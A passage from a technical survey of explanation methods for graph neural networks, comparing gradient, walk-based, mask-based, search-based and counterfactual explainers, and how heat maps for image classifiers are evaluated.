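$$S(e) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-20\,(e-0.5)\right)}$$

With the edge present, the score is almost 1 and the gradient is about 0.0009. Removing the edge lowers the score to almost 0. Nearly all of the change happens around $e = 0.5$, where the gradient is 5, but every edge in the data is either present ($e = 1$) or absent ($e = 0$).

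The gradient can also have the wrong sign. *EvA* (2025), which searches for small changes to a graph that mislead a network, gives this as one reason for not using gradients. For example, suppose the score is $S(e) = 3e - 2e^2$, where $e = 1$ means the edge is present and $e = 0$ means it is removed. Removing the edge lowers the score from 1 to 0, but the gradient at $e = 1$ is −1, which suggests that removing it would raise the score.

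These examples show that edge gradients can mislead, but not how often. If the score changes roughly linearly as an edge's weight goes from 1 to 0, the gradient predicts the effect of removing that edge quite well. In Kasanishi and colleagues' test on graphs with attached houses, the plain gradient did slightly better than GNNExplainer. GNNExplainer itself uses gradient descent to learn a weight between 0 and 1 for each edge, so it also runs the network on graphs with fractional edges. Yuan, Yu, Gui and Ji warn that such weights make the adjacency matrix no longer discrete and may introduce new meaning or noise. The conclusion in *GNNExplainer* that gradients are unsuitable is therefore too strong.

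A partial remedy is to add up gradients along a path from an absent edge to a present one. Integrated gradients, a method first developed mainly for image networks, does this for all inputs at once. For an input $x$ and a baseline $x'$, the score of part $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\left(x' + t\,(x-x')\right)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

For images, the baseline for integrated gradients is often a black picture. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, applied the method to edges to find which ones to change in an attack on a graph network. They started from an adjacency matrix of zeros to score removing edges and from a matrix of ones to score adding them. They approximated the integral with a finite number of steps, using more for nodes that the network classified by a narrow margin.

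With one edge, integrated gradients give exactly the effect of removing it, so they handle both formulas above correctly. With several edges, the method strengthens all of them together. The scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the full and empty graphs, but a single score need not equal the effect of removing that edge. Two edges get ½ each whether the output requires both or either one is enough. Integrated gradients therefore handle steep intervals but not interactions between edges. They also rely on graphs with fractional edges, which were absent from the network's training data.

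Simpson, Millar and colleagues (2025), in *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, object that a straight line has no meaning in a discrete graph. Their method instead follows the shortest paths from a distant node to the node whose prediction it explains. At each step, it multiplies the difference in features between successive nodes by the gradient. On one set of graphs with house-shaped motifs, hiding the nodes it selected lowered the predicted probability by 0.056 on average, compared with 0.034 for the best version of ordinary integrated gradients. On Cora, ordinary integrated gradients with a noisy baseline did slightly better.

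The new path never changes the adjacency matrix, so it avoids fractional edges but cannot show what would happen if an edge were absent. It is a different way to score nodes and features, and does not resolve the objection about edges.

Image networks also have trouble with gradients that level off, and hiding an object is not a small change either. But a picture with one slightly darker pixel is still an ordinary picture, so the gradient at least describes a change that could happen.

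### Connections and types of relation carry meaning

The highest-scoring nodes or edges of a graph may not be connected to each other. In SubgraphX, Yuan and colleagues consider only connected subgraphs because they find disconnected nodes hard to understand. This restriction can make an explanation less faithful to what the network uses. If a network adds up evidence from two groups of atoms at opposite ends of a molecule, a connected explanation must either leave one out or include the atoms between them, which may not matter to the prediction.

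Connectedness also matters for faithfulness when the network classifies a single node. An edge can affect the prediction only if its messages reach that node within the available layers. *GNNExplainer* therefore requires every explanation to be a valid computation graph. A set of high-scoring edges with a missing link fails this requirement because it omits a step that the evidence needed to reach the node.

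Edges can also differ in type, as in a knowledge base, which Bahi describes as a set of entities joined by typed relations. Suppose a network receives "man riding horse" as two nodes and an edge of the type "riding". A node map can mark the man and the horse, but it would look the same if the network had used "feeding" instead. *GNNExplainer* handles this by learning a separate mask for each type of edge. A gradient method can similarly calculate a gradient for each type, so this is again a limit of node scores, not of gradients.

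Similarly, a heatmap that highlights both a man and the horse he is on does not show whether the network recognised riding. But an image network receives only pixels and has to infer the relation from them, so a pixel map still covers its whole input.

### Scoring walks

One remedy is to score the routes that information takes through the network. Schnake and colleagues define a walk as a sequence of nodes, one for the input and one for each layer. Each step of a walk either follows an edge or stays at the same node, since a layer also passes on the node's own features. In the chain a–b–c with two layers, the five walks that start at a are a–a–a, a–a–b, a–b–a, a–b–b and a–b–c. Five more start at c, and each of the ten walks adds 1 to the score of 10.

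Both earlier maps can be computed from these ten walks. Adding up the walks by first node gives 5, 0 and 5, and adding them up by last node gives 3, 4 and 3. Removing b lowers the score by 8 because eight of the ten walks pass through it.

Walks also predict the effect of keeping only part of the graph. Removing c leaves four walks that start at a, and the network's score on the pair a–b is 4. Adding the scores of a and b would instead give 5 from the input map and 7 from the last-layer map. The walks give the exact score here because this small network is linear. With ReLU, they usually give an approximation.

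Schnake and colleagues derive the method from a Taylor expansion, which describes a function through its derivatives. They differentiate the network's output once per layer, each time with respect to an edge, so each term concerns a group of edges acting together. In a two-layer network, for example, they take the second derivative with respect to two edges. If the network is piecewise linear and has no constant terms, the terms of the expansion add up exactly to its output.

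High-order derivatives are expensive and noisy in a real network. Their method, GNN-LRP, instead uses layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the layers and divides it into shares at each one. For Kipf and Welling's kind of network, the rule is

$$R_{jKL\ldots} = \sum_{k\in K} \frac{\lambda_{JK}\,h_j\,\hat w_{jk}}{\sum_{J'}\sum_{j'\in J'}\lambda_{J'K}\,h_{j'}\,\hat w_{j'k}}\;R_{kL\ldots}$$

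Capital letters stand for nodes in successive layers and small letters for channels at those nodes. $R_{kL\ldots}$ is the relevance passed back to channel $k$ of node $K$ from node $L$ and the nodes after it. The fraction is the share of that channel's input from channel $j$ of node $J$, given the activation $h_j$, the edge weight $\lambda_{JK}$ and the layer's weight $\hat w_{jk}$. A setting $\gamma$ increases the positive weights to give $\hat w = w + \gamma\max(0,w)$, which makes the result less noisy.

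Ordinary backpropagation would add up everything that arrives at node $K$ without recording how much came by each route. GNN-LRP blocks all but one node in each layer, so each backward pass gives the relevance of one walk. Standard software for calculating gradients can do this after a small change to the forward pass.

To test the explanations, Schnake and colleagues added nodes to an empty graph in the order each method gave and averaged the network's output over these steps. A higher average is better, but averages are comparable only within a column because each network has its own scale.

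| Explanation | Synthetic graphs | Sentences | Photographs (VGG-16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node scores from LRP | 2.29 | 19.58 | 13.18 |
| Edge scores from GNNExplainer | 2.65 | 20.23 | not tested |
| Walks from GNN-LRP | 2.72 | 20.05 | 14.04 |
| Random order | 0.75 | 15.27 | 7.90 |

The first and third rows are the most informative comparison. Both use LRP, and adding up the walk scores by first node gives the node scores, so the gain comes from keeping the walks separate. The gain is modest but appears in every column. GNNExplainer did slightly better than GNN-LRP on the sentences. Neither LRP row is a test of Grad-CAM.

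For the sentences, the graph was a grammatical tree with words as nodes, and the task was to recognise positive or negative sentiment. A simpler model that processed each word separately counted "like" as positive even after "didn't". The walks showed that the graph network combined neighbouring words and avoided this mistake. In another experiment, a network predicted the energy of molecules from their atoms and the distances between them. The walks showed that, averaged over 1,000 molecules, higher-order bonds contributed more than single bonds. The network had inferred this relation by itself, since its input did not include bond types.

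Schnake and colleagues also treated VGG-16 as a graph network on a lattice. In a picture it labelled "dumbbell", the middle layers separately detected the dumbbell and the arm holding it. In the last convolutional block, the walks from both converged on a point near the wrist, so the network had combined the arm and dumbbell into one pattern. A heat map could mark both but would not show that the network had combined them. Mixed features and joint effects therefore occur on regular lattices as well as irregular graphs.

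The main drawback is the number of walks. In the tree with three neighbours per node, 64 three-step walks lead to a given node from the 22 nodes within reach, and each further layer multiplies the number by four. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2023), in *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, made the search for the most relevant walks much faster. Their method works backwards through the layers and keeps only the best continuation from each point, so the time needed to find the top walk grows in proportion to the number of layers instead of exponentially.

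The shortcut is exact for walks through individual channels. It ranks these walks by absolute value, then selects the positive ones. Ranking by absolute value is necessary because the product of two negative factors is positive, which would otherwise disrupt the search. A walk through nodes combines many channels, so the best continuation can no longer be chosen separately. For these walks, Xiong and colleagues use an approximation that averages over channels, and report that its error was negligible in their tests.

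### Removing messages

*FlowX* (Gui, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) also scores routes through the network, called message flows. In its example, roads 1 and 5 lead into a crossroads and roads 3 and 4 lead out. An edge explanation can mark all four roads as causes of a traffic jam, but it does not show whether the cars from road 1 leave by road 3 or road 4, which a planner would need to know before building an overpass.

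FlowX measures how the network's output changes when messages are missing. Several flows share each edge, so it cannot remove one flow alone and instead removes one edge in one layer at a time. In each round, it deletes all these layer edges one by one in random order. After each deletion, it divides the change in output equally among the flows that have just disappeared. Averaging over many rounds, typically 50, approximates each flow's Shapley value.

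In its second stage, FlowX learns how much weight to give to deletions made early in a round, when most other messages are still present, and to those made late. Backpropagation trains these weights so that either removing the chosen flows changes the prediction or keeping only those flows preserves it. The initial scores, from the first stage, require only forward passes. Because that stage deletes edges completely, the scores do not depend on how the network responds to fractional edges, but they are affected by how it responds to graphs with many messages missing, which may be just as unlike the graphs it was trained on.

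Gui and colleagues criticise GNN-LRP for following the scheme of multiplying gradients by inputs, which fails Adebayo and colleagues' test with randomised weights. This is only a weak reason for caution, because Binder and colleagues found that the test favours noisy maps, and GNN-LRP's $\gamma$ setting is meant to reduce noise.

To test whether flows add information, Gui and colleagues built artificial traffic graphs with 20 nodes and 19 edges, where the label depended on whether more car flows or bicycle flows crossed the busiest junction. They measured the smallest share of all flows, or of all edges, that an explanation had to select to cover every true flow. Methods based on flows needed a much smaller share. But the task was designed around flows, and the measure also favours them. A three-layer network on such a graph has several hundred flows, so one flow is far less than 1% of the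 total, while the two roads it uses are more than 10% of the edges.

Gui and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training two masks with the same objective. One had a weight for each flow, and the other, GNNExplainer, had a weight for each edge. They converted the results to edge scores before comparing them. The flow mask did better on seven of nine datasets when they removed the selected edges, and on six when they kept only those edges. Keeping track of routes therefore seems to improve an explanation even when the reader sees only edges, though not on every kind of graph.

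## How do subgraph explainers choose a subgraph?

A graph with 24 edges, slightly fewer than the average molecule in BBBP, has $2^{24} = 16{,}777{,}216$ subsets of edges, and any of them could be the explanation. At a thousand runs of the network per second, testing them all would take more than four and a half hours for one prediction. Fixing the explanation's size in advance helps only with small graphs. There are 42,504 ways to choose 5 edges out of 24, but about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 out of 100.

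Subgraph explainers avoid checking every possible subgraph. GNNExplainer gives each edge a weight and fits the weights by gradient descent. PGExplainer trains a second network to predict the weights, and SubgraphX searches a small fraction of the connected subgraphs. Each method needs a way to score subgraphs and a way to keep them small.

### GNNExplainer: fitting a mask to one prediction

*GNNExplainer* defines the best explanation as the subgraph $G_S$, with node features $X_S$, that has the highest mutual information with the network's prediction $Y$:

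$$\max_{G_S}\; MI\big(Y,(G_S,X_S)\big) = H(Y) - H\big(Y \mid G=G_S,\, X=X_S\big)$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is zero when the network gives one class a probability of 1 and highest when all classes are equally likely. The trained network is fixed, so $H(Y)$ is constant. Maximising the mutual information therefore means minimising the network's uncertainty when it receives only the subgraph.

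Low uncertainty alone is not enough. Suppose the network gives a molecule a 90% probability of being toxic. A subgraph that it classifies as harmless with 99% probability has lower entropy than one it classifies as toxic with 90% probability, but it reverses the prediction. The version of the objective that GNNExplainer uses in practice avoids this by specifying the predicted class $\hat y$:

$$\min_M\; -\log P\big(Y=\hat y \mid G = A\odot\sigma(M),\; X\big)$$

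GNNExplainer looks for a subgraph on which the network still gives the original class a high probability. It assigns an adjustable number to each edge in the adjacency matrix $A$ and stores these numbers in $M$. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns each number into a weight between 0 and 1. GNNExplainer then runs the network on the weighted graph, calculates how the loss would change with each number in $M$, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the loss. It repeats this 100 to 300 times.

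With this loss alone, keeping every edge would usually be a good solution, so GNNExplainer adds two penalties. One is the sum of all edge weights, multiplied by 0.005 in the paper's experiments. If this were the only penalty and each edge counted once, an edge would be worth keeping when it raised the probability of the class by more than about 0.5%, for example from 0.900 to 0.905. The other is the entropy of each weight, which is 0.69 for a weight of 0.5, 0.20 for 0.95 and zero for 0 or 1. It pushes each weight towards 0 (drop the edge) or 1 (keep it).

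A saliency map uses one gradient, taken at the full graph, while fitting a mask recomputes the gradient as the mask moves away from the full graph. This helps in the earlier example, where the prediction depended on an edge whose gradient was almost zero. If the score in that example is the probability of the class, the size penalty reduces the edge's weight to about 0.91, where the gradient has grown enough to balance the penalty. An irrelevant edge has no such gradient, so its weight falls towards zero.

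The weights can also be read as probabilities, so an edge with weight 0.3 appears in a random subgraph 30% of the time. An exact calculation would average the loss over many random subgraphs, but GNNExplainer runs the network once, on the average graph, which can give a different result. For example, if the score is $\mathrm{ReLU}(e_1+e_2-1)$ and both weights are 0.5, the single run gives 0, but the true average is 0.25 because a random subgraph contains both edges a quarter of the time. *GNNExplainer* acknowledges that the mathematical justification for this step requires convexity, which neural networks lack, and relies on the good explanations it found in experiments.

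GNNExplainer can also learn a feature mask $F$, with one weight per node feature that applies to every node in the explanation. Setting a masked feature to zero could go wrong, since zero may itself be informative. The method therefore replaces it with a value $Z$ drawn from the dataset:

$$X = Z + (X_S - Z)\odot F$$

A weight of 1 keeps the original feature and a weight of 0 replaces it. Edges have no replacement value, so masking an edge shrinks the message sent along it.

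The user has to choose the size of the explanation, $K_M$, and the maximum number of features, which was 5 in the experiments. $K_M$ is an upper limit in the theory but works as a lower limit in the experiments, where the method uses the highest threshold on the edge weights that still leaves an explanation of at least that size. $K_M$ was 10 for real graphs. For artificial graphs with planted motifs, it was the size of the correct answer, which a user would not normally know.

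The selected edges don't have to be connected. When the network classifies a single node, *GNNExplainer* keeps the connected piece that contains that node. When the network classifies a whole graph, every node contributes directly to the output, so the mask can select several separate pieces. The method then keeps the largest one. It does not test this piece on its own during fitting, so the piece may not preserve the prediction.

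Bajaj, Chu and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks*, found that GNNExplainer gave different explanations for the same prediction on different runs. Redundancy is one possible reason. If a molecule has two nitro groups and either is enough for the prediction, the size penalty favours keeping only one, but the objective doesn't determine which.

### PGExplainer: one network that predicts the masks

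GNNExplainer fits a new mask for every prediction, which becomes impractical with millions of nodes. *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) introduced PGExplainer, which trains one small network to produce the masks for a whole set of graphs.

For the edge between nodes $i$ and $j$, the small network takes the final features $z_i$ and $z_j$ that the graph network calculated and outputs one number, $\omega_{ij}$. To explain the label of node $v$, the small network also takes $z_v$, because an edge can matter for one node's label but not for another's.

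During training, $\omega_{ij}$ sets the odds that the edge belongs to the explanation. PGExplainer draws a random number $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1 for each edge and calculates the edge's weight:

$$\hat e_{ij} = \sigma\left(\frac{\log\epsilon - \log(1-\epsilon) + \omega_{ij}}{\tau}\right)$$

An $\omega$ of 2 corresponds to an 88% chance of including the edge. If the draw is $\epsilon = 0.1$, the weight is 0.45 at a temperature $\tau$ of 1 and 0.12 at a temperature of 0.1. A low temperature therefore pushes the weights towards 0 or 1, so the weighted graph is closer to a real subgraph. Unlike an all-or-nothing choice, the formula still has a gradient with respect to $\omega$.

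The graph network then runs on the weighted graph. *Explainability in subgraphs-enhanced Graph Neural Networks* (2022) gives the loss as the mismatch between the new prediction and the original one, measured by cross-entropy, plus a penalty on the sum of the weights. Training changes only the small network. After training, the user chooses how many of the highest-ranked edges to keep as the subgraph.

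The main gain is speed. In a test by Yuan and colleagues on molecules from BBBP, training took 362 seconds, and each explanation then took 0.02 seconds. GNNExplainer took 16.2 seconds per molecule, so at these speeds training first takes less total time when there are at least 23 molecules to explain.

A shared network can also make the explanations more consistent. When Bajaj and colleagues added noise to graphs without changing the predictions, PGExplainer's explanations generally changed less than GNNExplainer's. The advantage depended on the data. PGExplainer did well on a set of molecules with many common structures, such as carbon rings, but much worse on two datasets whose graphs had less in common.

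PGExplainer predicts the mask for a new graph from patterns in its training graphs. It does not check that mask against the graph network, so the mask may fail on an unusual graph. GNNExplainer does test each mask on the graph being explained while fitting the mask.

Symmetry also limits what PGExplainer can select. Atoms in symmetrical positions have identical final features, so the small network gives their bonds identical weights. If a molecule has two symmetrical nitro groups and one is enough for the prediction, PGExplainer cannot rank one above the other. Its explanation will be more consistent than GNNExplainer's but may be larger than necessary.

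Luo and colleagues describe PGExplainer as having a "global view" of the model. The NeurIPS (2020) meta-review of *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* includes a request not to call the results "global explanations". That objection seems fair, since PGExplainer shares one network across all graphs but still produces a separate mask for each. It also masks only edges, not features.

### SubgraphX: searching connected subgraphs

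SubgraphX searches connected subgraphs with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a large tree of options by repeatedly following promising paths. The root of the tree is the full graph. Each branch removes one node along with its edges, and if this splits the graph, only the largest piece remains. A path ends when the subgraph has no more than $N_{\min}$ nodes. The user sets $N_{\min}$, which is an upper limit on the subgraph's size despite its name.

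In each of 20 rounds, the search follows one path from the root to its end. At every step, it chooses the branch with the highest sum of the average score of the final subgraphs that earlier rounds reached through that branch and a bonus for branches that score well themselves but have had few visits. The best final subgraph from all rounds is the explanation.

The order in which SubgraphX prunes nodes affects both its speed and the quality of its explanations. At each step it considers at most 12 nodes for removal, either those with the fewest neighbours or those with the most. In a test on 50 molecules, starting with the least connected nodes took 107 seconds per molecule, and starting with the most connected took 22 seconds. The faster order gave somewhat worse explanations. Removing them lowered the predicted probability by 0.61 on average, compared with 0.66 for the slower order.

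The score is a Shapley value, with the entire subgraph as one player and each nearby node outside it as another. Suppose the players are a subgraph $S$ and two other nodes, $a$ and $b$, and the network gives these probabilities for the class:

| Players present | Probability |
|---|---|
| $S$ alone, or $S$ and $b$ | 0.6 |
| $S$ and $a$, or all three | 0.9 |
| Any set without $S$ | 0 |

The players can join in six different orders. In three of them $S$ joins before $a$ and adds 0.6, and in the other three it joins after $a$ and adds 0.9. The Shapley value of $S$ is the average, 0.75. Testing $S$ alone would give 0.6, and removing it from the full graph would give 0.9. The Shapley value therefore counts what $S$ adds both with and without its surroundings.

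Larger graphs have too many combinations of nodes to test them all, so SubgraphX averages over 100 random sets of nodes, drawn only from those close enough to exchange messages with the subgraph. Each set requires two runs of the network, one with the subgraph and one without it. Scoring 12 possible removals for a single step down the search tree therefore takes 2,400 runs.

| Method | Time per molecule, BBBP | Time per molecule, Mutagenicity |
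|---|---|---|
| SubgraphX | 77.8 s | 77.8 s |
| GNNExplainer | 16.2 s | 1.2 s |
| PGExplainer, after training | 0.02 s | 0.01 s |

The BBBP times come from Yuan and colleagues, and the others from Bajaj and colleagues. GNNExplainer's times differ by a factor of 13, so the ratios between methods are only rough. Yuan and colleagues also report that SubgraphX is 11 times faster than a version that samples from all nodes in the graph, but that version used 1,000 random sets instead of 100, which probably explains most of the difference.

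SubgraphX represents an absent node by setting its features to zero and leaving its edges in place. Yuan and colleagues chose this because graph networks react strongly to changes in structure. But an "absent" node can still pass on messages. In the earlier chain a–b–c, b's only feature is already zero, so SubgraphX would give b a value of zero, even though a and c need it to exchange messages. When Bajaj and colleagues blocked the messages in the explanation instead of zeroing features, SubgraphX did far worse than in its original tests.

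### Keeping a prediction and changing it

GNNExplainer and PGExplainer search for a subgraph that is enough on its own to preserve the prediction, as DD-CAM does with the channels of an image network. Counterfactual explainers search for the smallest change that would alter the prediction, usually a set of edges to delete. The two approaches can give different explanations of the same network.

| What the network needs | Smallest set that keeps the prediction | Smallest set whose removal changes it |
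|---|---|---|
| Both of two edges | both edges | either edge |
| At least one of two edges | either edge | both edges |

A chemist who wants to change a prediction therefore needs the second kind of explanation.

CF-GNNExplainer optimises only the effect of removal, separately for each graph. Bajaj and colleagues combine both aims in their own method, RCExplainer. Like PGExplainer, it trains a small network that gives each edge a weight $M_{ij}$ based on the final features of its two nodes. It then runs the graph network on two versions of the graph, one with the weights $M_{ij}$ and one with the opposite weights, $1-M_{ij}$. Training minimises

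$$\lambda L_{\text{same}} + (1-\lambda)L_{\text{opp}} + \beta R_{\text{sparse}} + \mu R_{\text{discrete}}$$

$L_{\text{same}}$ is low when the kept part leads to the original prediction, and $L_{\text{opp}}$ is low when the rest of the graph does not. The last two terms penalize size and intermediate weights, as in GNNExplainer. The explanation includes every edge with a weight above 0.5, so the user controls its size only indirectly, through $\beta$. The user sets the balance between $L_{\text{same}}$ and $L_{\text{opp}}$ with $\lambda$.

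RCExplainer measures the first two terms using the network's decision boundaries instead of its probabilities. In networks with ReLU, these boundaries are made of flat pieces in the space of final features. Bajaj and colleagues group the training graphs into regions bounded by such pieces, each containing many graphs with the same prediction. The kept part should be on the same side of every boundary as the full graph, while the rest should be on the other side of at least one. Because many graphs share the boundaries, the explanation should depend less on noise in any one graph. In the noise test, RCExplainer was more consistent than a version that used probabilities.

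Moving the rest of the graph across a decision boundary does not guarantee a counterfactual, because one class can occupy several regions and the label may stay the same. The size penalty favours small sets of edges but does not ensure that the chosen set is the smallest that works. A user who needs a real counterfactual can check for one by deleting the chosen edges and running the network again.

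Deleting edges can also produce a graph that makes no sense, such as a molecule with a missing bond. MEG, which Bajaj and colleagues describe as a related method, uses knowledge of chemistry to generate counterfactual molecules, so it is hard to apply outside chemistry.

### Edges that act together

Several newer methods look for edges with a joint effect. *GISExplainer* (Xian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares the Shapley value of a group of edges, treated as one player, with the sum of the edges' separate values. This difference, like the second derivative for a pair of edges, is positive if the network needs the edges together and negative if they are redundant.

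GISExplainer explains predictions for single nodes. It starts at the node and repeatedly adds the connected edge that most increases the total interaction in the subgraph. It stops when no candidates remain or the total falls, so the user does not have to choose the subgraph's size. The total ignores signs, so redundancy counts as much as cooperation. If a network only adds up the contributions of its edges, every interaction is zero, so the total misses even large contributions.

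Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026) take a different approach in *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls*. Their method, SeeExplainer, divides the graph into pieces before testing any of them. They argue that a nitro group can contribute more than the sum of its bonds, so an explainer should test it as a whole.

For a graph with $n$ nodes, SeeExplainer starts with the $\sqrt n$ nodes with the most neighbours and divides the graph into pieces by assigning every other node to one of these centres, working outwards along the edges. The quality of a piece is its number of edges divided by its number of nodes. SeeExplainer then splits each piece in two if the qualities of the two parts add up to more than the quality of the whole.

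Nitrobenzene has nine atoms besides hydrogen, so it starts with three centres. One is the nitrogen, which forms a nitro group with the two oxygens. This group has two bonds and three atoms, so its quality is 0.67. Separating one oxygen would leave a pair with a quality of 0.5 and a single atom with a quality of 0, so the group stays together.

The same rule breaks up rings. A ring of six carbons has six bonds and a quality of 1, but two chains of three carbons have a combined quality of 1.33. SeeExplainer would therefore split a benzene ring and test the halves separately. The rule depends only on the graph's shape, not on the trained network, so the pieces may not match the groups of edges that the network uses together.

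SeeExplainer next removes each piece, and each edge between pieces, and records how far the network's output falls. It keeps the pieces and edges whose removal has a larger effect than removing one original edge does on average. This threshold also means the user does not have to choose a size for the subgraph. A piece with two average edges would pass even if their effects simply added up, so passing does not show that a piece's edges act together, although Chen and colleagues interpret it as evidence that they do.

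One test of the method's parts used MUTAG, a set of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations in bacteria. The score is higher when removing the explanation changes the network's output a lot and keeping only the explanation changes it little. For one network, the full explanation, made up of pieces of the graph and the edges between them, scored 64. The pieces alone scored 16, and the edges alone scored 12. The explanation therefore relies on both parts, although the reduced versions are also smaller, which may have lowered their scores.

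SeeExplainer has no size setting, which makes it difficult to compare with other methods. Chen and colleagues averaged every method's scores over explanations that left out 50% to 90% of the graph. SeeExplainer's scores hardly varied across these levels because its output does not depend on them. Its explanations may therefore have been larger than the other methods' at the levels that left out more of the graph.

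### What replaces a removed edge

Most mask-based explainers multiply the message along an edge by a weight, which removes information but also makes the message smaller. A signal that passes through three successive edges, each with a weight of 0.5, arrives at about an eighth of its original strength. *NICE* (Luo, Yin and colleagues, 2026) points out that the prediction may then change because the signals are unusually weak, not because the edges carried important information.

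Better explanations alone do not solve this problem. In experiments, masking everything outside the labelled correct subgraph still shifted the network's internal features clearly away from those for the full graph, and the messages usually shrank further with each layer.

Their method, NICE, replaces part of a message with noise of the same strength. If $m$ is the original message and $\varepsilon$ is a vector of the same length in a random direction, the new message is

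$$\sqrt{\rho}\,m + \sqrt{1-\rho}\;\varepsilon$$

A $\rho$ of 1 gives the original message and a $\rho$ of 0 gives only noise. A random direction has zero dot product with $m$ on average, so the expected squared length is still $\rho\lVert m\rVert^2+(1-\rho)\lVert m\rVert^2=\lVert m\rVert^2$.

NICE learns a value of $\rho$ for each edge that restores the original prediction with as few clean messages as possible. It uses 16 draws of noise at each step and penalises settings that work for some draws but not others. It then scores the edges with a form of integrated gradients, adding up each edge's effect along a path from pure noise to the learned setting. The user chooses how strongly to favour small explanations and where to cut off the ranking. In the tests, the cutoff was the top 30% of edges.

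The noise did keep the network closer to its normal behaviour. On R-Count, a set of molecules for a ring-counting task, the paper's measure of damage to the prediction fell from 0.57 with masking to 0.02 with noise when the correct edges stayed intact. But with noise it was only 0.04 when random edges stayed intact. On R-Max, a related dataset, noise gave 0.14 for the correct edges and 0.13 for random ones, so the measure hardly distinguished good explanations from bad ones in these two tests. Masking did somewhat better on R-Max, with 0.36 for the correct edges and 0.48 for random ones.

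NICE nevertheless ranked the labelled edges better than nine other methods on all eight of its benchmarks, so its learned scores evidently contain useful information that this simple comparison does not show. The comparison does suggest that keeping messages at their normal strength is not enough for an explainer, because the prediction must also change when important information is removed.

### Choosing the size and other preferences

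SubgraphX has to remove more nodes to reach a smaller explanation, so smaller explanations take longer to find. *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* (Verma, Deshmukh and Dasgupta, 2026) uses the same kind of tree search but builds the subgraph by adding nodes. On MUTAG, its method was 1.9 times as fast as SubgraphX with a limit of 12 edges and 3.9 times as fast with a limit of 6.

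A larger size limit does not always produce a better explanation. SubgraphX was tested on artificial graphs containing either a house or a five-node ring, and scored on whether its subgraph preserved the prediction and whether removing that subgraph changed it. The score fell from 0.8 with a limit of 6 edges to 0.6 with a limit of 12. Verma and colleagues suggest that SubgraphX stops pruning as soon as the subgraph fits the limit, which leaves unnecessary edges at its margins. Their own search can return a subgraph smaller than the limit.

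The user sets the maximum number of edges, supplies a list of familiar motifs, and chooses three weights, one each for effects on the prediction, similarity to the listed motifs, and stability when the graph changes slightly. Most explainers build such preferences into a fixed objective, but here the user can vary them and see how the explanation changes.

On the artificial graphs, the scores for motifs and for effects on the prediction rose together, because the planted shape determined the label. On MUTAG, with a list of 20 chemical motifs, the two scores conflicted. Putting more weight on familiar motifs made the explanations easier for a chemist to recognise but less faithful to the network.

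## How are heat maps for images tested?

The four main ways to test a heat map are comparing it with labelled objects, removing parts of the picture, retraining the network on pictures with parts removed, and asking people. An explanation can be easy to recognise and still be unfaithful to the network, so a useful test must distinguish explanations that are faithful from those that are only easy to recognise.

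### Does the heat fall on the object?

The task in the ImageNet localisation challenge is to classify a picture and draw a box around the object. Selvaraju and colleagues tested Grad-CAM on this task using VGG-16, which had been trained without boxes. They drew a box around the largest connected region of the map above a 15% cutoff. The top prediction had the wrong class or a poor box for 56.5% of validation images, compared with 57.2% for CAM and 61.1% for Simonyan and colleagues' saliency maps.

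These error rates include misclassified images. The ordinary VGG-16 mislabelled 30.4% of the images, and the version rebuilt for CAM mislabelled 33.4%. Among correctly labelled images, about 62% had a good box with Grad-CAM and 64% with CAM. Grad-CAM's narrow lead therefore came from the better classifier, not from better maps.

The pointing game, which needs no box, takes the hottest point of the map for a class and counts a hit if that point lies on a labelled object of the class. Selvaraju and colleagues ran it on the five highest-scoring classes for each picture and added an option to reject a class if its map stayed below a threshold. They also counted a hit when the rejected class was absent from the picture. Grad-CAM scored 70.58% and c-MWP, the image version of contrastive excitation backpropagation, scored 60.30%. The option to reject probably helped Grad-CAM, because c-MWP tended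 to mark arbitrary regions for absent classes.

Both tests measure plausibility. The older classifier that Bach and colleagues studied relied on water to recognise boats. A faithful map of that classifier would be hottest in the water, which the pointing game would count as a miss, while a method that marked the boat regardless of what the classifier used would score a hit. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) make the same objection in *RISE*, using a classifier that recognises cars partly by the road.

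A low score is just as hard to interpret. *AutoSIGHT* (2025) cites a comparison of seven methods on chest X-rays in which Grad-CAM located disease best, but all seven did poorly compared with human experts. The maps may have been wrong, or they may have correctly shown that the network used something other than the disease.

Another test compares heat maps with where people look. For a network that answers questions about pictures, Selvaraju and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.136 between Grad-CAM maps and records of where people looked to answer the same questions. This was better than chance, but the low correlation doesn't show that the maps are wrong, because the network may use different parts of a picture than people do.

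Localisation scores are more useful when the aim is to find objects. For example, Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to outline objects, using heat maps as rough starting points. The overlap with the true outlines was 49.6% with Grad-CAM maps and 44.6% with CAM maps.

### Does the score fall without the hot regions?

Perturbation tests change the picture and run the network again, so they need no labelled objects. The simplest test covers one patch at a time and records how much the class score changes. This produces an occlusion map, which researchers can compare with the heat map.

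Selvaraju and colleagues compared heat maps with occlusion maps for 2,510 photographs. The average rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, so even the highest of the three is weak. The correlations were much higher for the question-answering network, at 0.60 for Grad-CAM and 0.42 for guided backpropagation.

Occlusion maps are also an imperfect standard, because they cover only one patch at a time and can miss redundant evidence, such as a second cat in the photograph. *Beyond Occlusion* (2025) still uses agreement with occlusion to compare faster methods on prostate tissue, because earlier work had found that occlusion maps worked well for pathologists. HiResCAM's maps consistently agreed with the occlusion maps and took only one pass through the network. HiResCAM is therefore a good substitute for occlusion in this task, but it may miss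 the same evidence.

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced two tests that remove or add many pixels in the order the map ranks them:

- Deletion starts with the full picture and removes the hottest pixels first. The probability of the class should fall quickly.
- Insertion starts with an empty or blurred picture and adds the hottest pixels first. The probability should rise quickly.

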